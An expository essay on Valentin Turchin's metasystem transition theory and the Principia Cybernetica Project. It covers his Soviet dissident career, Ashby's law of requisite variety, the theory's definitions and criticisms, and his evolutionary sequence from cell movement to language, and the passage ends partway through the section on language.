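# Metasystem transition theory and the Principia Cybernetica Project

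## Valentin Turchin and the cybernetics he started from

According to metasystem transition theory, the large steps in the evolution of life, and later of thought, share one form. Several systems come under the control of a new mechanism, and the whole then works as a single system with one more level of control than its parts had. The Soviet physicist and computer scientist Valentin Turchin worked out the idea in the 1960s and applied it to everything from the first nerve cells to modern science. He also predicted from it that people too would join into larger units. In 1990 he founded the Principia Cybernetica Project with two younger systems scientists, Cliff Joslyn and Francis Heylighen, to build a philosophy on the theory.

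Nearly all the theory's terms come from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s.

### From reactor physics to dissent

Turchin (1931–2010) came from Podolsk, a town south of Moscow. He took a degree in theoretical physics at Moscow University in 1952 and then worked on neutrons and solids at the nuclear research institute in Obninsk. In 1964 he moved to the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, now the Keldysh Institute, and turned to computing. There he wrote Refal, a programming language for manipulating symbolic expressions. It spread widely in the Soviet Union, and he later used it as the basis for his work on programs that transform other programs.

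Turchin became politically active in 1968. Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science at Columbia University, describes this period in his foreword to Turchin (1977), *The Phenomenon of Science*. That year Turchin signed letters against the crackdown on dissidents that accompanied the invasion of Czechoslovakia. He also wrote "The Inertia of Fear", an essay against the remains of Stalinism, which circulated in samizdat, the underground copying of manuscripts. In 1970 he, the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the historian Roy Medvedev addressed an open letter to the Soviet leaders on the need for democratization. By 1973 he had helped found the Moscow group of Amnesty International.

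When the Soviet press attacked Sakharov in September 1973, Turchin was one of the few who defended him in public. His institute denounced him, demoted him from head of a laboratory to senior researcher, and dismissed him in July 1974. Other employers then turned him away. The sources differ on why he lost his laboratory. The biography on Principia Cybernetica Web, the project's own site, attributes it to the samizdat essay, whereas Graham, who wrote while Turchin was still in Moscow, attributes it to the defence of Sakharov. Joslyn's (1986) review of Turchin's two books, *The Phenomenon of Science, by Valentin F. Turchin*, places the lost post at an institute that designed automated systems for the construction industry, so it was not the Keldysh Institute that dismissed him.

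For three years his wife, a mathematician, supported the family. American universities invited him in 1974 and 1975, but the Soviet government refused him an exit visa. The police searched his apartment and interrogated him. In 1977, when he would probably have been imprisoned if he had stayed, the family left for the United States. Turchin taught computer science at City College of New York from 1979 until he retired in 1999.

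### A science the state had come to like

Cybernetics was nearly a forbidden subject in the Soviet Union in the early 1950s, but by 1961 it had official support. Soviet philosophers and journalists at first denounced it as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and the 1954 edition of a standard philosophical dictionary did the same. Suspicion of anything American played a part. Cybernetics also seemed to conflict with official Marxism, which held that matter, life and society each had their own kind of laws, because it described people and machines in the same terms. But the armed forces needed computers, and after Stalin's death the mathematicians who worked on them defended cybernetics in print, most prominently in the country's leading philosophical journal in 1955. The Academy of Sciences set up a council for cybernetics in 1959, and in 1961 the Communist Party included the subject in its programme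 as one of the tools for running a modern economy.

Some of the old opposition survived. In the preface to his book, Turchin complains of philosophers who see cybernetics as intruding on their field and accuse its practitioners of making the truth crude. He replied that physics and astronomy had once relieved philosophers of the need to speculate about nature, and that cybernetics would now do the same for much of the theory of knowledge. This claim was provocative to philosophers, but by 1970 it was not dangerous to make. Graham points out that the book also relies on an idea Soviet students were routinely taught, Hegel's principle that a change in quantity can turn into a change in quality. Most Marxists would have found much of the book familiar, though they would have balked at Turchin's speculation about a "Super-Being" formed out of many people.

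Turchin's politics stopped the publication of *The Phenomenon of Science*, which he finished around 1970, before his troubles at work began. By Graham's account, a leading Soviet publishing house accepted the book after its reviewers praised it, and dropped it only after Turchin had come under attack on other grounds. Principia Cybernetica Web's *"The Phenomenon of Science", a book on MSTT* (the initials stand for metasystem transition theory) also reports good reviews, followed by rejection because of the author's dissident activity. Both accounts come from Turchin's side, the first from a foreword to his own book and the second from a project he helped to found, and neither names the publisher. But they fit the dates, and Turchin's writing to the Politburo was a more obvious reason to reject the book than its treatment of society as an outgrowth of biology.

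The manuscript of *The Phenomenon of Science* reached the West, and Columbia University Press published Brand Frentz's English translation in 1977, the year Turchin emigrated. *The Inertia of Fear*, by then a full book about totalitarianism and the kind of society that might replace it, came out in Russian in New York in 1978 and in English in 1981. After the English edition of *The Phenomenon of Science* went out of print, the Principia Cybernetica Project scanned it and put the whole text online. A Russian edition came out in Moscow in 2000, some thirty years after Turchin wrote the book.

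### Control, feedback and goals

In *The Initial Stages of Evolution*, the book's first chapter, Turchin defines a system as an object that consists of other objects, its subsystems. Anything can count as a system in this sense, so the term is useful only for describing how one thing is a subsystem of another. A system has states, and the state of one subsystem can influence the state of another. Control is purposeful organization of this kind over time, in which one system constrains what another does in order to reach or maintain a goal. The term doesn't imply political power, and it applies regardless of what the parts are made of. Turchin notes that the same cybernetic description may fit a radar circuit, a computer program and the human nervous system.

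The standard illustration of feedback is a thermostat. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby that gave the field much of its teaching material, uses a laboratory water bath. The goal is to keep the water between 36 and 37 °C, though draughts, cold water and cold objects dropped into the bath can push it out of that range. When a thermometer registers a fall in temperature, a switch turns on a heater, and when the water has warmed, the switch turns the heater off. Feedback is this closed loop, in which the temperature acts on the heater and the heater acts back on the temperature. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it would keep warming the water even in a heat wave.

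Ashby also gives a test for the quality of such a device. A buyer could run two baths for a day each and compare their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record contains no information about the day's disturbances, because a good regulator stops that information from reaching the thing it protects.

A thermostat's designer chooses its goal, but Turchin wanted an example of a goal that nobody had chosen. His second chapter, *Hierarchical Structures*, describes an imaginary sea animal that does best at 16 °C. One of its nerve cells fires faster or slower with the temperature of the water. A second cell has no connection to the outside and fires steadily at the rate the first would have at 16 °C. A muscle responds to the difference between the two rates by expanding or contracting the animal's shell, so that the animal rises toward warmer water or sinks into cooler water.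 The goal is the second cell's firing rate, and it requires no awareness or plan.

Turchin suggests that such an arrangement could arise through copying. Growth often duplicates parts of a nervous system, and a copy of the temperature-sensing cell might lose its link to the sensor. Such a copy would usually be useless, but if its steady signal happened to help the animal survive, selection would keep it. He admits that this account is hypothetical and shows only that a goal-seeking circuit could have evolved.

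Turchin sometimes writes as if nature had purposes. Joslyn objected to sentences that give nature tasks and next steps, because the whole difficulty of cybernetics is to explain purposeful behaviour without assuming a purpose at the start. Joslyn attributed this habit to translation and a popular style. Graham makes clear that evolution in Turchin's theory has no goals, although many of the organisms it produces do.

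### Levels

When a technician resets the water bath to 30 °C, the thermostat controls the heat and the technician controls the thermostat by changing its goal. Ashby calls the thermostat's role regulation and the technician's role control. The regulator holds the outcome at a target against disturbances, while the controller picks the target. The better the regulator works, the more completely the controller determines the outcome. A control hierarchy is a stack of such relations, in which each level acts on the one below.

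Turchin defines hierarchy more broadly, as any structure whose subsystems have numbered levels and interact according to the difference in level. His main worked example of perception is a device that must recognize a drawing of a house on a screen of 1,000 by 1,000 light-sensitive points, which deliver a million bits. At the first level, 400 detectors each look for one line segment and report its end points in 40 bits, or 16,000 bits in all. The second level looks for triangles, rectangles and parallelograms among the segments and needs 5,830 bits. The third checks whether the right polygons are in the right positions and outputs yes or no. Each level discards information the task does not require, so the device reacts to a round spot as it would to a blank screen.

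Turchin thinks that evolution could hardly have produced complex nervous systems in any other way. A wiring scheme for 100 sensors and 100 muscles, each either on or off, must assign every muscle a response to each of the 2^100 possible combinations of sensor states. There are therefore 2^(100 × 2^100) possible schemes, a number with roughly 4 × 10^31 digits, which is too many to search by trial and error. Evolution can, however, try out combinations of a few elements, keep one that works, copy it, and use the copies as elements in the next round of trials, which produces levels as a by-product.

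As evidence, Turchin cites an experiment by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they moved dark shapes in front of the animal. They found four types of cell in the retina, which responded respectively to lasting contrast, small convex objects, moving edges and sudden darkening. So the eye sorts the image into simple concepts before the brain receives it. The experiment supports layered recognition in animals, but it gives much weaker support to Turchin's general claim that every complex organized system has a hierarchy or several interwoven ones. He offers little more for that claim than that nobody knows a counterexample.

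### The law of requisite variety

How much can a controller control? Ashby gave this question its best-known answer, and he did it with a game. One player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The cell where they meet is the outcome, and the regulator wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible. Here is such a table with six disturbances and three responses:

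| Disturbance | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | d |
| 2 | c | a | e |
| 3 | d | e | a |
| 4 | b | d | f |
| 5 | f | b | c |
| 6 | e | f | b |

Ashby's condition is that no letter occurs twice in the same column. A regulator that always gives the same response therefore lets the full variety of disturbances through, so six disturbances produce six outcomes. A regulator that uses all three responses can answer the first three disturbances with responses 1, 2 and 3 and get *a* each time. Because each column contains *a* only once, the best it can do for the last three disturbances is get *b* each time, which leaves two outcomes, the fewest possible.

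Each response can produce a given outcome at most once, so three responses can bring at most three disturbances to the same outcome, and six disturbances leave at least 6/3 = 2 outcomes. To hold a single outcome against six disturbances, the regulator needs six responses. Ashby usually writes the general law with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is then at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. In bits, the example gives 2.58 − 1.58 = 1, or two outcomes.

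The law sets only a lower limit, so a regulator with plenty of responses may still fail to reach the outcome it needs if the table is badly arranged. Ashby also stressed that no experiment could overturn the law, because it describes what arrangements are possible in a rectangular table. The empirical question is whether a real situation has the kind of table to which the law applies.

A regulator often needs less variety than the disturbances it faces. Ashby allowed for cases where the surroundings absorb some of the variety before the regulator acts, as a tortoise's shell turns many different blows into the same negligible jolt. If each outcome could occur twice in a column, three responses might be enough for all six disturbances. Heylighen and Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this buffering. They use it to reject a popular, stronger version of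 the law, under which a controller must always have at least as much variety as the disturbances. A bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

Ashby also applied the law to politics. He argued that Hitler's control over Germany, commonly called total, amounted by the law to the regulating power of one man, and he left this claim to be tested in the future. The estimate is fair for what a single person can take in and decide. A dictator's officials add many more responses, but they then do most of the regulating, and their goals may differ from his.

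Turchin's book makes little use of the quantitative side of cybernetics. Graham placed it in the first generation of evolutionary schemes that could draw on information theory, but nine years later Joslyn complained that it never mentions entropy and refers to information only in passing. The early chapters partly support both men, since Turchin defines a quantity of information and counts the bits in his house detector. Joslyn wanted formulas for the entropy of a system, its parts and its surroundings, which would show how much freedom a new level of control gives the levels beneath it and how much it takes away. Without them, the claim that one level controls another remains qualitative.

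## What a metasystem transition is and how it is said to work

Turchin uses the metasystem transition to explain how the levels in a control hierarchy arise. In the third chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, he starts with the part of an organism that is its highest controlling device at the time. Several copies of this part (A1, A2, A3 and so on) come to exist side by side, and by trial and error a new subsystem, X, forms that controls them. X is then the highest controlling device until it is copied and controlled in the same way. Turchin calls X and the copies together a metasystem in relation to the copies, and he calls the step from one stage to the next a metasystem transition.

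Turchin and Joslyn later gave a more general definition in Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition* (written in 1993, last revised in 1999). It starts with a system S of any kind, which some process copies, possibly with variations, to make S1 to Sn. If these copies become subsystems of a new system S′, which also contains a mechanism C that controls their behaviour and production, then S′ is a metasystem with respect to S, and the creation of S′ is the transition. Since S′ is itself a system, the process can repeat with S′ in place of S, and several rounds produce multiple levels of control.

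### From single cells to an animal

Principia Cybernetica gives the origin of multicellular organisms as the classic example. S is a cell that can survive alone. It divides, and its descendants S1 to Sn differ slightly from one another. If they stay attached, they form a clump. At this point C is little more than whatever holds the cells together, and no separate part of the clump controls them.

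Selection turns the clump into an organism. Turchin argues that when copies live as separate beings, selection favours the better individual, but when they are elements of a more complex form, selection also acts on the structure of that form. A clump whose cells happen to have a useful arrangement will tend to outlast its rivals, and the arrangement will spread. Over many rounds of selection, C develops from simple adhesion into separate organs of control. In a modern animal, hormones and nerves control organs, which are made of tissues, which are made of cells.

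Cells also specialize as they become parts of a body. A free-living cell has to do everything for itself, but in a body other cells do most of the work, so each cell no longer needs many of its abilities. It adapts to a narrower activity and loses its capacity for others, which produces muscle cells and nerve cells.

Although the parts lose freedom in a metasystem transition, Principia Cybernetica Web describes the transition as adding a level of control and increasing the freedom and adaptability of the system overall. Turchin's reason, as Joslyn reports it, is that something outside conditions used to fix becomes variable, so trial and error can work on it. For example, genes fix how an animal that cannot learn responds to a stimulus, but an animal that can learn may try several responses and keep the best.

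Turchin also describes transitions by function, without mentioning parts. If *a* is the activity of the highest level before the transition, a new activity *b* appears that controls *a*. The later version writes this as "control of A = A′". For instance, control of movement is irritability, the ability to move in response to a stimulus. A chain of such formulas runs from the first movements of cells to human culture. Principia Cybernetica considers the functional description useful because it lets someone identify a transition without knowing the exact structure of the systems involved.

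### Control first, multiplication second

According to Turchin, a controller begins to form while there are still only a few copies of the subsystem it will control. Large-scale copying comes afterwards, because the controller makes extra copies useful to the organism. He calls this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level, meaning the level directly below the newest controller. He warns against the picture of cells accumulating in large numbers before a controller appears, which the definition suggests by mentioning copies first.

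Control has to start small, and nervous systems grew in layers, because trial and error can search only the combinations of a few elements. If each cell in a clump may or may not signal to each of the others, three cells allow 64 patterns of signalling, but ten allow about 10^27. A useful pattern can be very simple. Turchin points out that two light-sensitive cells on opposite sides of a body are enough to let an animal move toward or away from light, because the difference between their signals gives the direction. Evolution can then copy the pair or add sensors to it.

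In Principia Cybernetica's *Branching Growth of the Penultimate Level*, Turchin, Heylighen and Joslyn attribute the growth that follows to a feedback between C and the copies. Having more kinds of cell becomes useful only once C exists, and improving C becomes more important as the number of kinds increases. Growth therefore speeds up, then slows as the system approaches a new equilibrium. The whole, S′, also now controls replication and therefore how many copies there are. They find the same pattern in the genetic code. Once sequences of the four nucleotides that make up DNA coded for proteins, the chains grew to many thousands of nucleotides.

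When Joslyn reviewed the book in 1986, he found little explanation of the law and guessed that extra copies no longer harm the organism after the transition, so nothing holds back their exponential growth. One example is the human skull, which had to expand to fit the growing brain after the transition to thought. The later feedback argument is better because it gives a reason why extra copies help. But it assumes too readily that a better controller will arrive when one is needed. Each new kind of cell can malfunction in new ways, and by Ashby's law of requisite variety C needs enough different responses to deal with them. An animal with more cells than it can coordinate is worse off, and it does not get a better nervous system just because one would help. So the capacity of C should limit the growth. The three mention an equilibrium, but they give no way to estimate where it lies or how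 quickly a system reaches it.

### The stairway effect and the scale of a transition

In his fifth chapter, Turchin describes a baby on the bottom step of a giant stone stairway. For years the baby cannot climb even one step, but once it has grown enough to climb one, it can climb them all. Turchin calls this result of a small quantitative change the stairway effect. Freezing works in the same way, because once a liquid's molecules are cold enough for each to hold its neighbours in place, order spreads from one to the next.

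Turchin's main example of a metasystem transition is toolmaking. A person who uses tool B on objects of class A has added a level of control over those objects. The same person can make tool C to produce better B's, then tool D to improve C, and so on with no natural end. This works because people remain in place while the chain of tools lengthens. More generally, Turchin says that a system X can pass through X′, X″ and further stages only inside a broader system Y that maintains the right conditions. He calls Y an ultrametasystem.

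The origin of animals fits this picture less well. Cells formed tissues and tissues formed organs, but no toolmaker carried the method from one round to the next. The rounds had only natural selection in common, and that existed before the first of them. If natural selection is enough to make the living world an ultrametasystem, the stairway effect has applied since life began, and it cannot be used to identify any one step as the one that made the rest possible.

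The same chapter considers where in a system a transition happens. If a small group of cells in the visual part of an animal's nervous system becomes a metasystem, that part may work much better, the nervous system somewhat better and the animal slightly better. Turchin calls this a transition "in the provinces" and contrasts it with a transition in the nervous system itself, the highest stage of control, which matters far more to the animal. He suggests that every qualitative change in a system results from a transition at some level inside it, whereas an increase in the number of existing units is only quantitative. He considers this assumption highly probable, and on that basis calls the metasystem transition "the universal quantum of development".

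"Scale" later gained a second meaning. In the 1999 definition, the *scope* of a transition is the system S whose copies unite, and its *scale* is the number of copies. When an army forms out of conscripts, the scope is the individual conscript, not the society that drafted them. The minimum scale is one, so the formation of a controller over a single system counts as a metasystem transition even if the system has not multiplied.

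### Later refinements

In 1995 the journal *World Futures* published a special issue on the theory, "The Quantum of Evolution". Principia Cybernetica's *Metasystem Transition Theory* lists it as a major collection of papers by the project's three editors and invited authors. The contributors did not all mean the same thing by "metasystem transition". Jon Umerez and Alvaro Moreno, for example, treated the origin of life as the first such transition, whereas Turchin's list begins with movement.

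Heylighen based the definition on constraint instead, so it no longer depends on copies. Variety is the range of possible states, and he defines a system as a constraint on variety. The molecules of a cell could in principle be arranged in countless ways, but the cell confines them to a few. Variation is change over time, and a metasystem is a constraint on how these already constrained things vary. A cell in an embryo might develop into muscle, nerve or skin, and the body restricts which of these it becomes and when. Control is the special case in which a separate system exerts the constraint.

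Heylighen also reinterpreted transitions as phases of accelerated change within a continuous progression toward greater variety, driven by the feedback behind branching growth. This fits poorly with the word "quantum" in the issue's title, since a quantum is a discrete unit and a phase of faster change has no sharp beginning or end.

His approach admits some surprising cases, such as sexual reproduction. Principia Cybernetica Web, which refers to his paper, treats it as a metasystem transition in which the species is the metasystem. No sexual organism really reproduces itself, because its offspring always differ from it genetically. Only the species, with its more or less stable gene pool, maintains itself. A species constrains which genes can combine but has no separate mechanism to control them, so it would not count as a metasystem under the 1999 definition.

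In the same issue, Joslyn (1995), in *Semantic Control Systems*, instead considered a stricter notion of control, in which a system acts to keep something steady against disturbances by following a rule that could have been different. His example is a simple organism, much like Turchin's imaginary sea animal, for which "too hot" means "go down". Other rules were possible, but they might not have kept its temperature steady. Joslyn thought that this notion would give the theory a richer basis but exclude some cases, perhaps including the Brusselator, a model of a chemical reaction that settles into regular oscillations by itself. In his 1986 review he had suggested that self-organizing chemical systems of this sort might be metasystem transitions. In 1995 he left the formal definition of a transition for later work.

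In Turchin's mechanism, a system duplicates and control then forms over the duplicates. The biologist Alexei Sharov (1998), in *Metasystem Transitions in Biology*, calls such transitions homogeneous and adds heterogeneous ones, in which unlike components that used to be independent join through symbiosis. For example, mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell. Branching growth would apply only to the mitochondria here, since one host cell may hold hundreds of them.

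According to Sharov, either kind of transition succeeds only if cooperation between the components is evolutionarily stable, which roughly means that components that stop cooperating do not leave more descendants than those that continue. Cooperation fails in a tumour, where cells divide without restraint and outgrow their neighbours. Biologists who study how independent organisms join together treat this problem as central, because it is not obvious why selfish cells did not destroy every early clump of cells. Turchin includes a controller in his account but assumes that it works.

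### Joining and controlling

The definition covers two events that can happen separately. Units can join into a larger whole, and a new controller can form over an existing activity.

Turchin noticed this himself. He counts the formation of a multicellular organism as a transition, but a purely structural one with no functional description. Joslyn gives the example of digestion, where it makes no functional difference whether molecules, cells or tissues carry it out. For this reason the chain of formulas from movement to culture leaves out multicellularity. In other cases the copies are missing. When Turchin defines movement as the control of position, the units controlled are the parts of a cell responsible for metabolism and reproduction. These parts are not copies of one another, and position does not multiply.

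The 1999 definition widened the split. At a scale of one, control is enough and nothing needs to be joined, while the earliest clumps of cells qualify by joining with almost no control. A water bath that acquires a thermostat would therefore qualify, and so would a mat of sticky cells, though the two have little in common. The term has since become even looser. *Evolution of Complexity*, a page from CLEA, the Brussels research centre where Heylighen directs a group, defines a metasystem transition as the emergence of a new level during evolution, and its definition does not include control.

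Joslyn's 1986 attempt to formalize the metasystem transition leaves out control. He starts with a set of at least four subsystems and describes the transition as the appearance of a partition of the set into at least two groups that do not overlap. Four cells that settle into two pairs satisfy this condition, even if neither pair controls anything.

A defender could reply that joining and controlling are successive phases of one process, in which control appears over one or a few units, this makes further copies useful, and the copies then multiply inside the whole. The concept's unity would then depend on the law of branching growth being true of every transition. The law is plausible for nerve cells but much less so for the thermostat, since installing one does not create a need for many more water baths.

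### "From above"

In Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, a short statement of their philosophy from October 1989, Turchin and Joslyn call a metasystem transition a creative act by definition. They argue that a system's internal structure or logic cannot direct the transition alone, and that it must always come from outside causes, "from 'above'". Yet in the next section they place the major transitions within "the trial-and-error processes of natural selection". The version published in the journal *Kybernetes* (Turchin and Joslyn, 1990) kept the phrase about "above".

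If "above" means a higher level of control, the two statements conflict. Trial and error works with parts that already exist and needs no controller over them. On that reading, each new level would also need a still higher one to create it, up to the highest level of control in the universe, which Turchin and Joslyn identify with God in a pantheistic sense.

A milder reading avoids this, because they wrote only that internal structure cannot *solely* direct a transition. Whether a clump of cells survives depends on its surroundings as well as its own structure, so outside causes always play a part. They may have meant Turchin's broader system Y, which surrounds X while X changes. But on this reading the statement is true of all evolution by natural selection, including changes that add no level of control. The literal reading suits technology much better. An engineer who adds a thermostat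 to a water bath stands outside the system and acts on purpose. Turchin wrote programs that transform other programs, so the phrase may come partly from cases like that.

### What would count against the theory

In the Manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn define knowledge in terms of models that generate predictions, so it is fair to ask what their own theory predicts.

The broadest claim, that all the major steps in evolution are metasystem transitions, is very hard to refute. Turchin counts the first spear with a stone point as a transition because its maker joined two separate tools, and farming as another because people gained control over plants and animals that they had previously only gathered or hunted. Joining and control together cover most changes that anyone would call important. If a change adds nothing at the top of a system, an observer can still look for a transition elsewhere in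 it, "in the provinces".

The proposed measure of progress has a similar problem. Principia Cybernetica holds that transitions provide a kind of objective, quantitative measure of evolution that distinguishes progress from regress. Presumably this means counting levels. But the chain from movement to culture has six formulas and leaves out the multicellular body, so the total for human beings is six or seven, depending on whether purely structural transitions count. Without a rule for deciding this, two careful people could rank the same pair of organisms differently.

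Branching growth is easier to test, since it puts control before growth. A lineage that evolved bodies of many thousands of cells before it had any control over them would be a counterexample. But if sticking together already counts as control, no such lineage can exist, because cells that don't stick together don't form a body. Turchin also says that in a functional description a transition appears only after the penultimate level has branched out. A defender who learns that growth came before any visible control can always reply that rudimentary control was already there, unnoticed.

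Joslyn objected in his review that a new level should appear after its subsystems, but human culture, which Turchin places above thinking, probably arose together with thinking, and other primates may have a rudimentary culture of learned behaviour. Under the law of branching growth, the controller and the units it controls develop together from an early stage. This is a reasonable answer to Joslyn, but it makes it hard to imagine fossil or archaeological evidence that would show culture is not a level above thought.

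The project's members didn't present the theory as finished. Joslyn describes a method of stepwise formalization, in which successive definitions refine informal concepts, even if some definitions depend on one another. He offered his analysis of control as groundwork for a solid definition of the transition. Turchin's theory of knowledge also allows a statement to produce predictions indirectly, through more specific statements. This is a legitimate defence of a general framework, and many useful scientific ideas began less precisely than this one, but the evidence then has to come from the specific statements.

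One such statement could be that control appeared before large bodies in a particular group of organisms. To test it, biologists would need to choose a sign of control before looking at the group's history, and Joslyn's stricter sense of the word could supply one. They could ask, for instance, whether the cells of a colony change their rate of division to repair damage, and whether this ability evolved before or after the colonies became large. If large colonies came first in several groups, the law of branching growth would be wrong for the theory's classic example.

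## Turchin's sequence from movement to science

The most specific statements in Turchin's theory are six formulas that run from the first moving cells to human society. Each pairs an existing activity with a new one that controls it. Turchin counts the chemical origin of life as the first stage, which makes society the seventh.

| Activity under control | New activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | An amoeba wandering through water |
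| Movement | Irritability | A hydra that shrinks when something pricks it |
| Irritability | Complex reflex | A frog that snaps at small moving objects |
| Complex reflexes | Associating | A dog that salivates at a whistle |
| Associating | Thinking | A person who drives a nail with a bronze bust |
| Thinking | Culture | A tribe with a common language |

### From moving cells to learning animals

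A plant gains little by moving, because the light it absorbs depends on the area of its leaves. Early animals took in food molecules through their surface, and Turchin argues that they absorbed more when that surface moved relative to the water, even at random. A sponge gets the same benefit by staying in place and pumping water through itself. Selection therefore favoured structures such as cilia and flagella, which push a cell or the water around it, and an animal's position no longer depended on chance alone.

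Random movement is wasteful if the food is all on one side. Irritability makes movement depend on the surroundings, through direct links from cells that sense to cells that act. Turchin's example is the hydra, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish. To show how direct links could produce behaviour that looks purposeful, he models a hydra's tentacle as a chain of hinged segments with muscle strands along both sides, in which a touch at any point makes the neighbouring strands contract. When prey touches the tentacle, that part bends around it, which brings more points into contact, and the tentacle wraps around the prey without any central direction.

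Direct links between sensors and muscles allow few behaviours. If three sensors connect to three muscles in pairs, and each link either copies the sensor's state or reverses it, there are 2^3 = 8 possible arrangements. If each muscle's response can depend on all three sensors, there are 2^24, or nearly 17 million. Nerve cells between the sensors and muscles make these arrangements possible, and let the response depend on an internal goal as well as on the surroundings. For example, a cat crouches before it jumps. Crouching is useless on its own, so Turchin thinks it could not have evolved as a separate reflex. He defines the complex reflex as one in which a stimulus sets off a whole plan of action.

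Such plans can be very rigid. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1968) describes a frog that hunts on land by sight and whose eyes do not turn to follow prey as human eyes do. The frog will leap at an inedible object on a moving thread but can starve among insects that keep still. Principia Cybernetica Web prefers the ant as the typical animal of this stage. It also acknowledges that nerve nets probably developed through a series of transitions, which the single formula combines.

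An animal whose reflexes never change learns nothing from experience. Turchin calls states of the brain representations, and associating is the formation of new connections between them. In Pavlov's experiments, a dog hears a whistle each time it gets food. Turchin explains in *On the Path Toward the Human Being* that the whistle and the food come to evoke one combined representation. The whistle alone then evokes this representation, which includes food, so the dog salivates. Inherited instincts meanwhile become more general. A wolf cub inherits the urge to chase fleeing animals but has to learn how to catch them.

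Associations can also involve time, which lets an animal foresee what will happen next. A dog catches a lump of sugar in the air because its brain contains a model of the sugar's flight. Turchin compares such models to a candle in the tent of a commander besieging a fortress. An identical candle, lit at the same moment, is burning down toward gunpowder under the fortress wall, so the commander can tell when the explosion will come by watching his own candle. Turchin defines knowledge as the presence of such a model in the brain. By this definition, dogs have knowledge, and the stage of associating is already a stage of cognition.

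The order of these early steps is partly true by definition, because control of movement cannot come before movement. But bacteria that cannot move still respond to their surroundings by switching genes on and off, so sensitivity in a wider sense did not have to come after movement. No fossil record shows which came first.

The hydra is also a poor example of a simple reflex. It has no brain, but it has a net of nerve cells that signal to one another, so it belongs with the complex reflex. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues reported that box jellyfish, relatives of the hydra that also lack a central brain, learned to avoid faint grey bars after bumping into them a few times. Learning may therefore be nearly as old as nerve nets, or it may have evolved several times. The broad order is still sound, since cells moved long before any animal had nerves, and nerve nets came before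 large brains. But the evidence does not support a long period in which animals had nerve nets and could not learn.

### Thinking as control of association

According to Turchin, an animal associates two representations only when they occur together in its experience, usually many times. A person can connect any two at will, even an elder tree in the garden and an uncle in Kiev. This ability is useful because the brain directs action as well as sorting impressions. For example, a three-year-old connects the alarm clock with the teapot holder and feels an overwhelming desire to hit one with the other. Most such connections are useless, but trial and error retains the few useful ones, including some that the environment would never have produced by itself.

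Turchin sees the beginnings of this ability in play. A kitten that chases paper on a string has often caught and bitten the paper, so it is not fooled into taking it for prey. Yet the paper sets off part of the plan that the kitten uses for prey. The kitten has thus formed a representation of something that is both prey and not prey, which has no exact equivalent in reality. He thinks that play improves physical skills only as a side effect, and that children play because the mechanism for controlling associations needs to be used, much as lungs need air.

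Tools are Turchin's main evidence. Someone who has to drive a nail but has no hammer may notice a bronze bust of Napoleon, imagine hitting the nail with it, and then do so. A dog can learn to drag a bench to a fence and use it to jump over. An untrained dog knows that benches can move and will use one it finds beside the fence, but it won't think of putting one there. In Turchin's view, the dog can predict the result of combining the bench and the fence but can't imagine the combination as a goal.

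He illustrates this with a small puzzle. Suppose that an animal in situation A is trying to reach situation Z. It knows which situations lead directly to which others:

- A leads to B, C or D.
- B leads to E or F.
- D leads to G, H, I or J.
- H leads to B or C.
- I leads to B, C or Z.

No single action leads from A to Z, so the animal gives up or tries actions haphazardly. A person imagines taking each step and asks what would then be possible. The chains A → B → E and A → B → F do not reach Z, but eventually the person finds A → D → I → Z. Experience supplied the original list, and the person has added new lines by working on the list itself, which Turchin calls control of associating.

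He derives several other human traits from the same source. Animals need a reward or a punishment to learn, whereas babies learn without either and get bored when nothing is new. People can decide to memorize something, and they can set their own goals by making plans that go against their instincts. He also attributes the large human cortex to the law of branching growth, under which the devices that form associations multiplied.

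In *From Step to Step*, Turchin suggests that the frontal lobes store the arbitrary associations. Neurologists have found that damage there usually disturbs planning and self-control more than memory of facts. The finding counts against his suggestion, though it fits well with the idea that the frontal lobes control what other parts of the brain do.

The argument conflates the ability to connect unrelated things, such as the tree and the uncle, with the ability to combine known connections into a longer chain. The puzzle requires only the second ability, because every step in its solution was on the original list. An animal could have that ability without much of the first.

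Some animals also make tools, which Turchin regarded as the decisive human achievement. He reports that apes stack boxes to reach food and split a stick that is too thick to fit into a pipe. In 1960, Jane Goodall saw wild chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs and use the twigs to fish for termites. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools out of twigs to pull grubs from wood. These animals may not plan every step as a person would.

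Rats also learn without rewards. In 1930 the American psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food in it. When food appeared at the end, these rats soon ran the maze about as well as others that had found food there from the start. This result was already forty years old when Turchin finished his book, and it contradicts his claim that reinforcement is essential to animal learning.

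Turchin did think that higher animals had the rudiments of imagination, and that in our ancestors the ability crossed a threshold beyond which it mattered for survival. This is plausible, but it makes the difference between apes and people one of degree, and he still placed a firm boundary there. Shah, Commons and Harrigan, in *Comparisons of Animal "Smart" Using The First Four Stages of the Model*, take a more testable approach. They rank tasks by difficulty and assign a behavioural stage according to the tasks that an animal or a person completes. A crow and a child can then take the same test, and nobody has to decide beforehand which of them controls its associations.

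### Language and the shared model of the world

Turchin attributes people's importance in the history of life to society, and above all to language. Greater intelligence alone would not have made them very important, because animals already differed in intelligence. Dogs are more intelligent than frogs, and apes are more intelligent than dogs.

Turchin's simplest example of a deliberate association is naming, because the word "lion" has nothing in common with a lion. Even an early hunter who called the animal "rrrrr" would have gone through the lion's features in imagination and chosen one that a human voice could roughly reproduce, rather than mistaking the sound for a roar. Animals also signal danger, mating and the way home, and bees dance to show where they found nectar, but Turchin considers these signals part of instinct, which changes only as the species evolves.

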